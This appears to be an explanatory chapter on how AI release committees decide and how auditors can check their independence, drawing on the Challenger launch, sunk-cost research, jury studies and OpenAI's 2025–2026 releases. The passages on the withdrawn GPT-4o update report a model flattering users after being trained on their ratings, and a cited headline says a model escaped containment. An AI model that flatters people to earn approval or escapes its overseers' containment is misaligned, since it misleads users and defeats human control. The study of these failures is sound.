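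The experiment counted solutions and did not test whether groups reached the right decision. Other studies have found better results for the technique. Roberto (2012) describes an experiment with a murder mystery in which each member of a group held different clues. Groups with a devil's advocate did much better than groups without one. The advocates were told to question assumptions and probe the others' thinking, which may explain why the results differ from Nemeth's. Someone who argues a case has to be convincing, but asking "what have we not heard yet?" can bring out a missing clue even if the person asking holds no particular view.

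*Productive conflict in group decision making*, a 2002 experiment with 201 employees and managers, tested whether groups of three searched mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Having a member who truly preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. Combining the two can also help. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups made a series of investments, and those with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate stuck less to a losing course than the other groups did.

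A chair should therefore look for a real objector before appointing a pretend one. The private judgments people wrote before the meeting will often show that somebody is worried. The secretary can privately ask that person whether they would like time to present their concern. If they agree, the chair introduces them as someone who has a concern, not as someone playing a role. If they would rather stay anonymous, the secretary can put their question to the test team.

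If everyone on the committee really does agree, it can invite a known critic from outside. The Catholic Church did this after it abolished its official devil's advocate in 1983. It asked the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. The Church heard him out and decided that his argument was irrelevant. A developer may well dismiss its fiercest critic's argument too, but its committee will at least have had to answer someone who sincerely disagreed.

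## Deciding on release under deadlines and sunk effort

A committee can hear out every critic and still face a deadline for deciding whether to release the model. Tests measure only what the model can do, which doesn't depend on the deadline. But by the time the committee has to decide, the sales team has promised the model to customers, the company has rented servers, a rival may be about to launch, and some people in the room have spent a year on the project.

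Lost customers and idle servers are valid reasons to release, because a delay would cause those losses. Money and work already spent are sunk costs and should not affect the decision, because the company cannot recover them either way. Suppose the committee estimates a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would do $500 million of damage. Two more weeks of testing would have a 60% chance of finding the fault if it exists, and each week of delay costs $10 million. The testing would prevent 0.10 × 0.60 × $500 million = $30 million of damage on average and cost $20 million, so the committee should wait.

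If the testers find nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4.3%. Two more weeks of equally thorough testing would then prevent about $13 million of expected damage and cost another $20 million, so the committee should release the model, whatever it cost to build.

### Who has to prove what

A deadline can also shift the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Early on, the team has to show that the model is safe, but by launch week, when everything has been arranged, anyone with doubts may have to show that it is dangerous, even though nobody decided to change the rule.

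In the earlier test of 50 hacking tasks with a limit of 20%, the team can show that the model is below the limit only if the model completes 4 tasks or fewer, because the upper end of the confidence interval must stay under 20%. A doubter can show that the model is above the limit only if it completes 16 or more.

| Model's true success rate | Released if the team must show it is below 20% | Released unless a doubter shows it is above 20% |
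|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | over 99% |
| 20% | 2% | 97% |
| 25% | 0.2% | 84% |
| 30% | 0.02% | 57% |

With 5 to 15 successes, one rule blocks the model's release and the other allows it, even though both use the same test and limit.

### The Challenger launch

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known case of a reversed burden of proof. On the evening of January 27, 1986, NASA discussed the next morning's launch by teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. The forecast was for freezing temperatures, and the Thiokol engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would seal too slowly in the cold. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, their temperature at the coldest previous launch.

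NASA's managers objected. George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. There, Boisjoly and Thompson argued their case again and stopped when they saw that they were persuading no one. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason polled only the managers, and all four chose to launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

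Contractors normally had to prove they were ready to fly, but Lund later told the presidential commission on the accident that Thiokol had tried that night to prove the motor wouldn't work, and couldn't. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

The available evidence showed that nobody had proved the launch safe, though it was too weak to prove danger. The commission found O-ring damage on all four earlier flights with seals at 63°F or colder, and on three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. That night, the engineers concentrated on the flights with damage, one of which had taken place at 75°F, so the pattern was hard to see.

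The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes that pressure during the call explains the decision, and argues that the managers were following the rules. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces the problem to 1981, when engineers first found O-ring damage. They studied it, concluded that the seals still had a safety margin, and flew again. Each safe return made slightly worse damage look acceptable, a process Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. By 1986 NASA and Thiokol had formally accepted the risk many times. The engineers were asking to overturn a settled judgment in one evening, in an organisation that always challenged its contractors and wanted numbers.

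If pressure that night was decisive, giving the engineers a vote might have saved the crew. If Vaughan is right, a vote a year earlier would probably still have favoured launching, because most of the engineers had accepted the damage themselves. Both explanations can be true. The shuttle was still flying with those seals after years of accepted damage, and serious doubts did not stop this flight because the burden of proof had been reversed.

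An AI developer could drift in the same way. If it releases three models in a row with a written exception for the same failed test, the fourth exception will look routine. One precaution is to give every exception an expiry date and show the committee all current exceptions at each release.

### Does past effort really push people on?

In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the classic experiment on escalation of commitment, 240 business students played a company's finance chief. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for product development, while the others read that someone else had chosen. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division did either well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three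 groups, the chosen division got an average of between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

This result has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found that it made no difference who had made the first choice. People gave more money to whichever division was doing better. But the replication left out the step in which Staw's students wrote a short justification of their first choice. That step may matter, since people in Deutsch and Gerard's line experiment held on more firmly to answers they had written down.

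*Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists this attempt as failed and a 2022 attempt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

The broader claim that past spending affects people's choices has better support. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled 98 results from studies published between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence of this effect. Training in economics did not reliably protect people from it. The effect was stronger among students and young people, so experiments on students may exaggerate its strength in boardrooms.

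Results vary widely between studies. Roth and colleagues describe one in which people became steadily more willing to fund a project as more of its budget had been spent. In another, a computer treasure hunt, most players ignored what they had paid to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging there.

Roth and colleagues also note that researchers have often confused the effect of past spending with the wish to finish something nearly done. A release committee will find the two hard to separate, because a model a week from launch has already cost a lot and needs little more money. The low remaining cost is a sound reason to carry on.

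### Discussion can strengthen a lean toward launch

A committee that leans towards release may favour it more strongly after discussion. In the mock-jury study by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman described earlier, more than 3,000 people also rated how severely to punish a company, from 0 to 8. Juries whose median rating before discussion was 4 or higher usually ended with a higher rating, as in a case about a badly built yacht, while juries that started below 4 usually ended with a lower one, as in a case about a shopper who fell on an escalator.

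In a 2005 experiment by Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, about 60 people from a liberal city and a conservative city in Colorado discussed climate change and two other political issues in ten small groups. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. The anonymous opinions people gave afterwards shifted too, so many of them had changed their beliefs as well as their statements.

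The jurors and voters were not deciding whether to release a product, so release committees may behave differently. If they behave the same way, a panel whose members privately rate a model's danger at 2 or 3 out of 8 could settle on 1 after discussion without having learned anything new about the model. The written first judgments described earlier would at least make that shift visible.

### Testers outweighed by good numbers

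The withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how a committee can overrule a correct warning without silencing anyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company launched the update after good results in automated tests and in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, and some had worried about its tone. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily), and OpenAI had no release test for it.

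OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable measurements and a vague unease. It launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call", and completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it could see that the model was flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

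This is evidence that a company gave testers' impressions less weight than its metrics. The account doesn't describe anyone who feared objecting or softened a view to fit in, so it isn't evidence of social pressure. It also comes from OpenAI itself, which doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they had felt uneasy about every update, ignoring them was more reasonable than it looks now.

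The favourable measurements were also less independent than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it suspects rewarded agreeable answers, and its A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings would do well in those tests. The testers' assessment was the only check without this weakness.

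Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unhealthy personality, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It kept part of its wider commitment by adding tests for sycophancy, and published their results with GPT-5 in August 2025. The promise to block launches is harder to keep, and outsiders can hardly check it, because they learn that a tester's unease stopped a launch only if OpenAI announces it. OpenAI could make the promise checkable by publishing each year how many launches testers had objected to on such grounds and how many of those it had delayed.

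### A company that did stop

In August 2026 OpenAI paused expensive work on Astra, then an upcoming model, although the evidence about its hacking ability was still uncertain. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out "critical" ability, the highest level in its safety framework, after tests and expert assessments. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The pause covered all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

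Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

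Unlike Thiokol's engineers, nobody had to prove that Astra was dangerous, because failing to rule out the danger was enough to slow its release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also committed itself beforehand through a framework, first published in 2023, that required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. An advance commitment can therefore stop work for a few weeks even in a competitive market.

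It is less clear how much the rating contributed to the pause, which also followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week stop to that attack. By September 1 the company had confirmed the critical rating, restarted the large run and decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The people who judged when it was safe to resume worked for OpenAI, which was losing money while it waited.

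In *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) reports that online commenters doubted whether outsiders could verify OpenAI's account of the pause. Some suspected the pause was marketing or an excuse for a training run that was going badly. But investors were complaining about slow revenue growth that week, so the company had a commercial reason to continue training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports another pause in September.

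### What staff were saying in November 2026

Doubts inside the companies have persisted through a few weeks of delay. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two developers. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

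OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when that was costly, and pointed to a recent model whose training delays had given the company time to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and nobody knows what share of staff agrees with them. They fear what executives might do, which isn't evidence that anyone has overruled a safety reviewer. But their fears show that some reviewers may come to a release meeting expecting to be overruled, which makes them less likely to object.

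Mills also describes a debate about keeping the strongest models for internal use only. Without a public launch, most release committees would have no set occasion to meet. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and unreleased models were involved in the Hugging Face attack. Committee approval should therefore be required before company staff first use a model, as well as before its public launch.

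### Separating builders from deciders

Staw and Jerry Ross proposed that companies have one person start a project and another decide whether to continue it. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested this idea on 123 employees of an engineering firm. The employees read that the firm had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget on winning a customer who now seemed likely to choose a competitor. They could stop, or risk the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of earning back the $100,000. Continuing would cost $40,000 and return only $20,000 on average. Half the employees read that they had approved the budget themselves, and half that a predecessor had.

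The results conditionally supported separating the two roles. Telling people that the original decision had been reasonable did not help, although it was meant to make stopping feel less like a personal failure. The employees only imagined having approved the budget, and replications of Staw's experiment have had mixed results, so there is reason for modest expectations.

Keeping a model's builders off the release committee still makes sense, because their bonuses and reputations can depend on the launch even if their past effort doesn't sway them. But they also know the model best, so they can present the evidence and answer questions, then leave before the vote. A developer too small to find enough people who didn't work on the model can at least give the casting vote to someone from outside the project.

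### Writing down the burden of proof

The committee should agree on a one-sentence rule before testing begins, such as "If we cannot tell whether the model is below the limit, we do not release it." Without this rule, a committee nearing its deadline tends to release the model when it cannot tell.

The opposite rule, where a doubter has to show that something is wrong, is better for harms the developer can undo. If the worst outcome is that a model writes dull emails, for example, the developer can withdraw the update. A developer can divide possible faults into two lists according to whether it could undo the damage. Publishing a model's weights always belongs on the stricter list because it can't be reversed.

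When OpenAI's new monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert about a model in training, it pages the safety, security and research teams. According to OpenAI, these teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Because pausing is the default, an engineer who wants to pause doesn't have to persuade colleagues first, and a tired team that can't agree still knows what to do.

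### A stop that needs no majority

Mason's poll of four managers shows the weakness of requiring a majority, since whoever chooses the voters can choose the result. The alternative is to let one or two reviewers pause a launch briefly, as with the ten-day delay for formal objections described earlier.

Suppose nine reviewers judge independently. Each notices a serious fault 30% of the time when there is one, and wrongly objects to 5% of safe models.

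| Objections needed to stop the launch | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Five of nine (majority) | 10% | under 0.01% |
| Two of nine | 80% | 7% |
| One of nine | 96% | 37% |

Letting a single reviewer stop the launch will sometimes cause needless delays, and the committee can estimate their cost. With the earlier figures (a 10% chance of a fault, $500 million of damage and $20 million for a two-week delay), this rule prevents about $43 million more damage on average than requiring a majority, and costs about $7 million in needless delays. This assumes that the investigators find and fix the fault during the delay, which they won't always manage.

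For a minor update with a 1% chance of such a fault, letting one reviewer stop the release prevents only about $4 million of damage and costs about $7 million. Requiring two objections prevents about $3.5 million of damage and costs $1.4 million, so it works better for these updates. A developer could therefore let any one reviewer stop a major new model but require two objections to stop a routine update.

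Delaying a release also harms people outside the company, because those who could have used the model to find security flaws or treat patients have to wait. Precautions can cause similar harm after release. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. Colleagues would also learn to ignore alarms if many were false, so each stop needs a deadline and a named person who has to resolve it.

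### Recording overrides

Anyone who overrules a reviewer's decision to stop a release should write down the objection in the reviewer's own words, the reason for overruling it, what would show that overruling it was wrong, and a date for checking.

Having to justify themselves may not make executives more careful. Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that this kind of accountability reduced escalation of commitment, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication, from 2021, which failed.

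Keeping a record of testers' objections helps a company judge how much weight they deserve. Suppose a company releases 40 updates in two years, and its testers feel that 10 of them are "slightly off." If 3 of those 10 cause trouble, compared with 1 of the other 30, the rate of trouble is 30% for updates that felt off and about 3% for the rest. The next release committee can weigh that difference against a good A/B test result.

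## Checking whether reviewers judged independently

If a committee keeps its members' written first judgments, votes, objections and overrides, someone who wasn't at the meeting, such as an internal auditor, board member or regulator, can later check how independently the members judged. Published checks of this kind come mostly from hospitals, courts, drug panels and an aircraft maker. AI developers don't seem to have published any on their own reviewers.

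### What unanimity can show

An auditor can easily count how often the committee is unanimous, but can learn little from the count without knowing how hard the cases were. Suppose nine members each approve 80% of models. If all models were equally hard to judge and the members voted independently, they would all agree 0.8⁹ + 0.2⁹ ≈ 13% of the time. An auditor who finds that they all agree 42% of the time might suspect that members copied each other.

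Now suppose half the models are easy cases, which each member approves 98% of the time, and half are hard cases, which each member approves 62% of the time. Each member still approves 80% overall. All nine agree on 83% of the easy cases and 1% of the hard ones, or 42% of all cases, even though no member has influenced another.

Newham and Midjord's simulations of drug panels show the same problem. When the drugs looked promising from the start, panels that voted simultaneously, and so could not herd, were unanimous 28.5% of the time. Panels that started out undecided and did herd were unanimous 25% of the time. The fall in unanimity after the FDA switched to simultaneous votes is better evidence, because it compares similar panels under both voting rules.

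Unanimity can also mean that something fooled everyone. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that adding more unanimous evidence can make a conclusion less certain. One of its examples is a laboratory test of where a Roman pot came from, and the same numbers can be applied to reviewers. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each reviewer is normally right 70% of the time. In 1% of reviews, a misleading test report makes each reviewer 90% likely to say "safe", whatever the truth. The probability that the model is safe is then 95% after five unanimous "safe" votes, but 92% after nine and 62% after twenty.

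Nine independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time would rarely all agree. When they do, the chance that the report was misleading rises from 1% to 16%. Reviewers who are nearly always right would often be unanimous anyway, so an auditor needs to know how much these reviewers normally disagree. The auditor should first open reviews where the written first judgments differed but the final vote was unanimous.

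### Five stronger checks

| Check | Records needed | Calculation | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgments against final votes | Private judgments from before the discussion, final votes, reasons for changes | Share of changes with no new fact behind them, and how often each side gives in | Members learned something that nobody wrote down |
| Speaking order | An order drawn by lot, and every vote | How often neighbours agree, compared with the same votes shuffled | If nobody drew lots, like-minded people may sit together |
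| Planted faults | The list of faults, private notes, the report to the committee | Share noticed, and share of those that reviewers reported | Reviewers thought a fault too minor to report |
| Concerns after release | Dated notes from before release, faults found later | Share of later faults that someone had noted, and share of those the committee heard about | Some people note a worry about everything |
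| Confidential survey | Answers, and the number of people asked | Share who held back a concern, with a range for those who didn't answer | People with a grievance may be likelier to answer, or more afraid to |

### Who changed their vote

Even in an honest discussion, most reviewers who change their minds will move toward the majority. If nine independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time and split six to three, the six are right 93% of the time, so the other three usually should change their minds. So if the minority nearly always gives in, that is weak evidence of pressure.

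The reasons for the changes are more useful. If 20 members changed their votes in a year and 12 of them cited a fact that came up in the discussion, the auditor can concentrate on the other eight. When members give scores, those whose first score is extreme tend to give a milder one the second time, even if they have talked to nobody. The secretary can measure this effect by asking two members, chosen by lot, to reread the file and score it again before the meeting.

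An auditor can also compare how often each side gives in. Waters and Hans (2009) did this in *A Jury of One*, using confidential questionnaires that 3,497 jurors from four large American courts returned in sealed envelopes after criminal trials. Jurors reported what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". On 38% of juries, at least one juror would have decided differently from the jury as a whole, and other ways of counting put the figure as high as 54%. Of these 351 dissenters (10% of all jurors), 269 had gone along with the verdict and 82 had held out, so their juries reached no verdict.

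Among jurors who wanted to acquit while the majority wanted to convict, 35% held out, compared with only 12.5% of those who wanted to convict while the majority wanted to acquit. This could be because jurors are legally required to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. If a release committee is required to hold a model back when in doubt, its worried members should likewise hold out more often when outnumbered than its confident ones. If they give in more often, pressure to launch is a plausible explanation.

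The jury figures probably overstate how many people hid their real opinion. Waters and Hans acknowledge that some jurors may have answered with the verdict they favoured before deliberating. If so, jurors who were honestly persuaded by the others would count as dissenters. The dissenters who went along were also less certain of their first votes than other jurors, and over 40% of them said they had changed their minds during deliberations, compared with about 25% of the rest. A committee could avoid the ambiguity by asking, "After everything you heard in the meeting, would you have released the model if the decision had been yours alone?"

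### Whether speaking order matters

If members vote aloud in turn, the auditor can check whether consecutive voters agree more often than chance would predict. In a six-to-three vote, two members picked at random agree half the time, so about four of the eight consecutive pairs should match. If the average over many six-to-three votes is closer to six, later voters are probably following earlier ones.

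This test allows for how hard each case was, because it compares the votes on a case only with the same votes in shuffled order. But unanimous votes look the same in any order, so the test can't detect copying in cases where everyone copied. In a related comparison, Newham and Midjord found that panel members were about 6 percentage points more likely to match the previous voter when voting in turn than when voting simultaneously. They called this consistent with herding but not conclusive.

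When members vote simultaneously, only the order in which they speak can matter. The auditor then compares decisions where a worried member happened to speak first with those where a confident member did. In the ICML trial, Stelmakh and colleagues also asked the reviewer at the opposite extreme to join in later, so that roughly the same people took part regardless of who opened the discussion. A committee that copies the trial should do the same, because otherwise it may only measure differences in who took part.

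Few release committees make enough decisions for this test. Even if the first speaker's opinion moved the approval rate from 40% to 60%, a huge effect, the auditor would need about 200 decisions for an 80% chance of detecting it. The test is better suited to groups that grade hundreds of individual faults a year.

### Planted faults

The checks so far can't show whether reviewers missed something, because nobody knows the right answer. Rating jobs solve this with planted items, and a review can do the same. Someone outside the review adds known faults to the test file, such as a transcript with a wrong drug dose or a chart that omits the failed runs. The auditor then compares the reviewers' private notes with what they told the committee.

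Hospital researchers have run a version of this with people. In a 2012 study by St.Pierre, Scholler and colleagues, *Äußern Assistenzärzte und Pflegekräfte sicherheitsrelevante Bedenken?* ("Do residents and nurses voice safety concerns?"), senior doctors secretly agreed to make seven mistakes while anaesthetising a simulated patient. They worked with 41 junior doctors and 18 nurses from their own hospital. Afterwards, the researchers asked the junior doctors and nurses which mistakes they had noticed.

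The junior doctors and nurses could correct three of the mistakes only by speaking up. They noticed these mistakes 66% of the time, but mentioned only 28% of the ones they noticed. Most of those remarks were hints or a single question, such as "Succinylcholine?", which the senior doctor had been told to ignore. They clearly described only 11% of the problems they noticed. When the senior doctor ordered a potentially lethal dose of metoprolol, 24% didn't notice the danger and 64% noticed it but said nothing.

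An auditor of AI reviews can use the researchers' scale, which distinguishes between saying nothing, hinting, raising a problem once, and stating it clearly. "Some variation in dosage answers" is a hint, while "the model recommended twice the safe dose" is a clear statement. Some of the other mistakes could be fixed without speaking up, and people who noticed those mistakes silently fixed them 65% of the time. If a safety reviewer similarly repairs a broken test without reporting it, the committee never learns that the test was unreliable.

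One weakness of the hospital study is that people said only afterwards what they had noticed. Some may have claimed to have seen a mistake they had missed, and others may have denied seeing one to avoid admitting that they had kept quiet. Notes written during the review are better evidence, but only if reviewers trust that their managers won't read them. Otherwise, reviewers may leave a worry out of their notes too, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that they never saw the fault.

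Planted mistakes can also show whether a remedy works. *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013) describes a simulation in which a supervisor ordered a blood transfusion for a patient who had refused one on religious grounds. Most trainees complied, and even in teams set up without a hierarchy, most didn't question the order. A chair who tells everyone at the table that they are equal therefore shouldn't assume that this is enough to make them speak up.

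### An invented example with 20 faults

In a hypothetical example, an auditor plants 20 faults in a year's reviews. Reviewers note 16 of them privately but report 9 to the committee.

| | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to see: not in anyone's notes | 4 of 20 | 20% | 6% to 44% |
| Failure to say: noted but not reported | 7 of 16 | 44% | 20% to 70% |
| Never reached the committee | 11 of 20 | 55% | 32% to 77% |

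The two failures need different remedies. If training helped the reviewers notice all 20 faults but they still reported the same share of what they noticed, the committee would learn of roughly 11 faults instead of 9. If they reported every fault they already notice, it would learn of 16.

However, 20 faults are too few to show which failure is bigger. If missing faults were equally likely to be lost at either stage, a split at least as uneven as 4 and 7 would occur more than half the time. With four times as many faults and the same proportions, the interval for failure to say would narrow to about 31% to 57%. Even that interval assumes the faults are independent. If one reviewer kept back all seven unreported faults, the auditor can't draw a conclusion about the whole committee from that reviewer's behavior.

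The example also doesn't show why reviewers left out the seven faults. They may have thought them trivial, so two outsiders should first decide, from the written criteria, which planted faults belong in a report. To test for pressure, the auditor can randomly assign similar faults to models with and without a launch date. Suppose each group contained eight of the 16 noted faults, and reviewers reported seven in the group without a launch date but only two in the group with one. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time, so even a small audit can detect a strong effect of the deadline.

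Reviewers should know beforehand that some files will contain planted faults, but not which ones. The auditor must reveal every planted fault before the committee decides. Otherwise the committee might delay a sound model, or spend the meeting on an invented problem and overlook a real one.

### Concerns that surface after release

Real faults that users find after a release also provide a test. Suppose users report 12 serious faults in the first six months. Dated notes show that reviewers had recorded five of them beforehand, but the committee's papers mention only two of those five. The committee never heard about the other three.

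The dates are essential because, after a failure, people easily believe that they saw it coming. The auditor also has to count the worries that never materialized. A reviewer who listed 200 possible problems will have predicted most of the real ones, but a committee could hardly have acted on the list. The count can't include faults that nobody has found yet, so a low number soon after release is only mildly reassuring.

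*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* used later safety warnings to judge drug panels in a similar way, but it could show only that a panel had missed something. An auditor who has the members' private notes can also tell whether a member saw the problem and kept quiet.

### Confidential surveys

Boeing employs about a thousand engineers who certify the safety of its aircraft on behalf of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Their position closely resembles that of a developer's own safety reviewers. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing commissioned a Harvard professor, Eugene Soltes, to survey these engineers. Gates reports in *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary* that 71% answered. Just under 14% perceived interference from management, and 24% feared retaliation if they reported any. In Boeing's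 2019 survey, 44% had reported undue pressure and 37% had feared retaliation.

Because some people didn't answer, the share of everyone asked who perceived interference could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the non-respondents did, to 39%, if all of them did. The fall from 44% to 14% may also be partly because the question changed from "undue pressure" to "interference". Soltes added that around 20% of staff in large multinationals typically report a fear of retaliation, so a survey needs a comparison group as well as a percentage.

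Other aviation surveys had worse problems. AVweb's *Survey Says FAA Inspectors Feel Pressure To Accommodate Business* describes a survey sent to 7,000 FAA staff, of whom 25% replied. If half of those who replied had felt pressure, the share among all 7,000 could have been anywhere from 12.5% to 87.5%. An earlier FAA inquiry at Boeing found concerns about independence among 35% of its sample, but that sample was only 32 of about 1,400 people, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. Some of the 32 said the pressure came from fellow engineers who wanted to stay on schedule, so a survey should include questions about colleagues as well as managers.

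Surveys can also miss how the pressure works. An expert panel that Congress ordered combined seven surveys with more than 250 interviews and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report* says that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. An auditor at an AI developer could check for this kind of retaliation by comparing the pay rises and contract renewals of people who objected with those of similar colleagues who didn't.

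People may also underestimate their own silence. In *Silence that may kill* (2012), 1,751 aircrew members said they had kept quiet in half of the situations where they could have spoken up, mostly because they feared damaging relationships or being punished, or because of operational pressure. AACN's *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* reports that about half of health workers who saw a mistake or a broken rule said they had fully confronted the person responsible. In the German simulator, people spoke up about only 28% of the dangers they noticed. The people and situations differed, but Asch's subjects also underestimated how often they had given in. Asking about one recent review ("Did you hold back a concern about this model?") is safer than asking about a person's general habits.

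When people might lie even in a confidential survey, researchers can use a list experiment, which EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* also calls the item count technique. A random half of the staff see three harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last Friday", and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same three plus "I held back a safety concern this year". If the first group averages 1.4 and the second 1.6, about 20% of staff held back a safety concern, but nobody has revealed their own answer.

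This protection makes the estimate much less precise, a drawback that Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) examine in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*. With 1,000 people, the margin of error might be about 12 percentage points, compared with 2 or 3 for a direct question. With 60 people, it would be around 50 points, which makes the result useless. A large vendor could use the method with its raters, but a developer with a few dozen safety reviewers would do better to have an outsider ask them directly.

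### When a measure becomes a target

All of these measures become less reliable once people gain or lose by them. If a developer believes that healthy committees are rarely unanimous and rewards disagreement, members can take turns casting a harmless "no". The Sanhedrin had a rule with this weakness. Gunn and colleagues describe how it acquitted a defendant whom all the judges found guilty, because it took unanimity to mean that they had overlooked something in the defence's favour. A judge sure of the defendant's guilt could therefore have had a reason to make sure somebody voted to acquit.

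Other measures are just as easy to game. Reviewers who want a good score on planted faults can report everything that looks odd, so the auditor should count false alarms too. Reviewers who don't want to be recorded changing their minds can write a first judgment that matches the result they expect. The FAA's expert panel found that Boeing measured its safety training by how many employees had completed it, not by what they had learned.

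A developer can reduce the temptation by keeping these figures out of appraisals and bonuses and letting only the auditor see individual results. The auditor should also read a sample of the objections. A reviewer with a sincere objection usually names a test result or missing evidence that could change the decision, which someone objecting only to fill a quota has little reason to look for.
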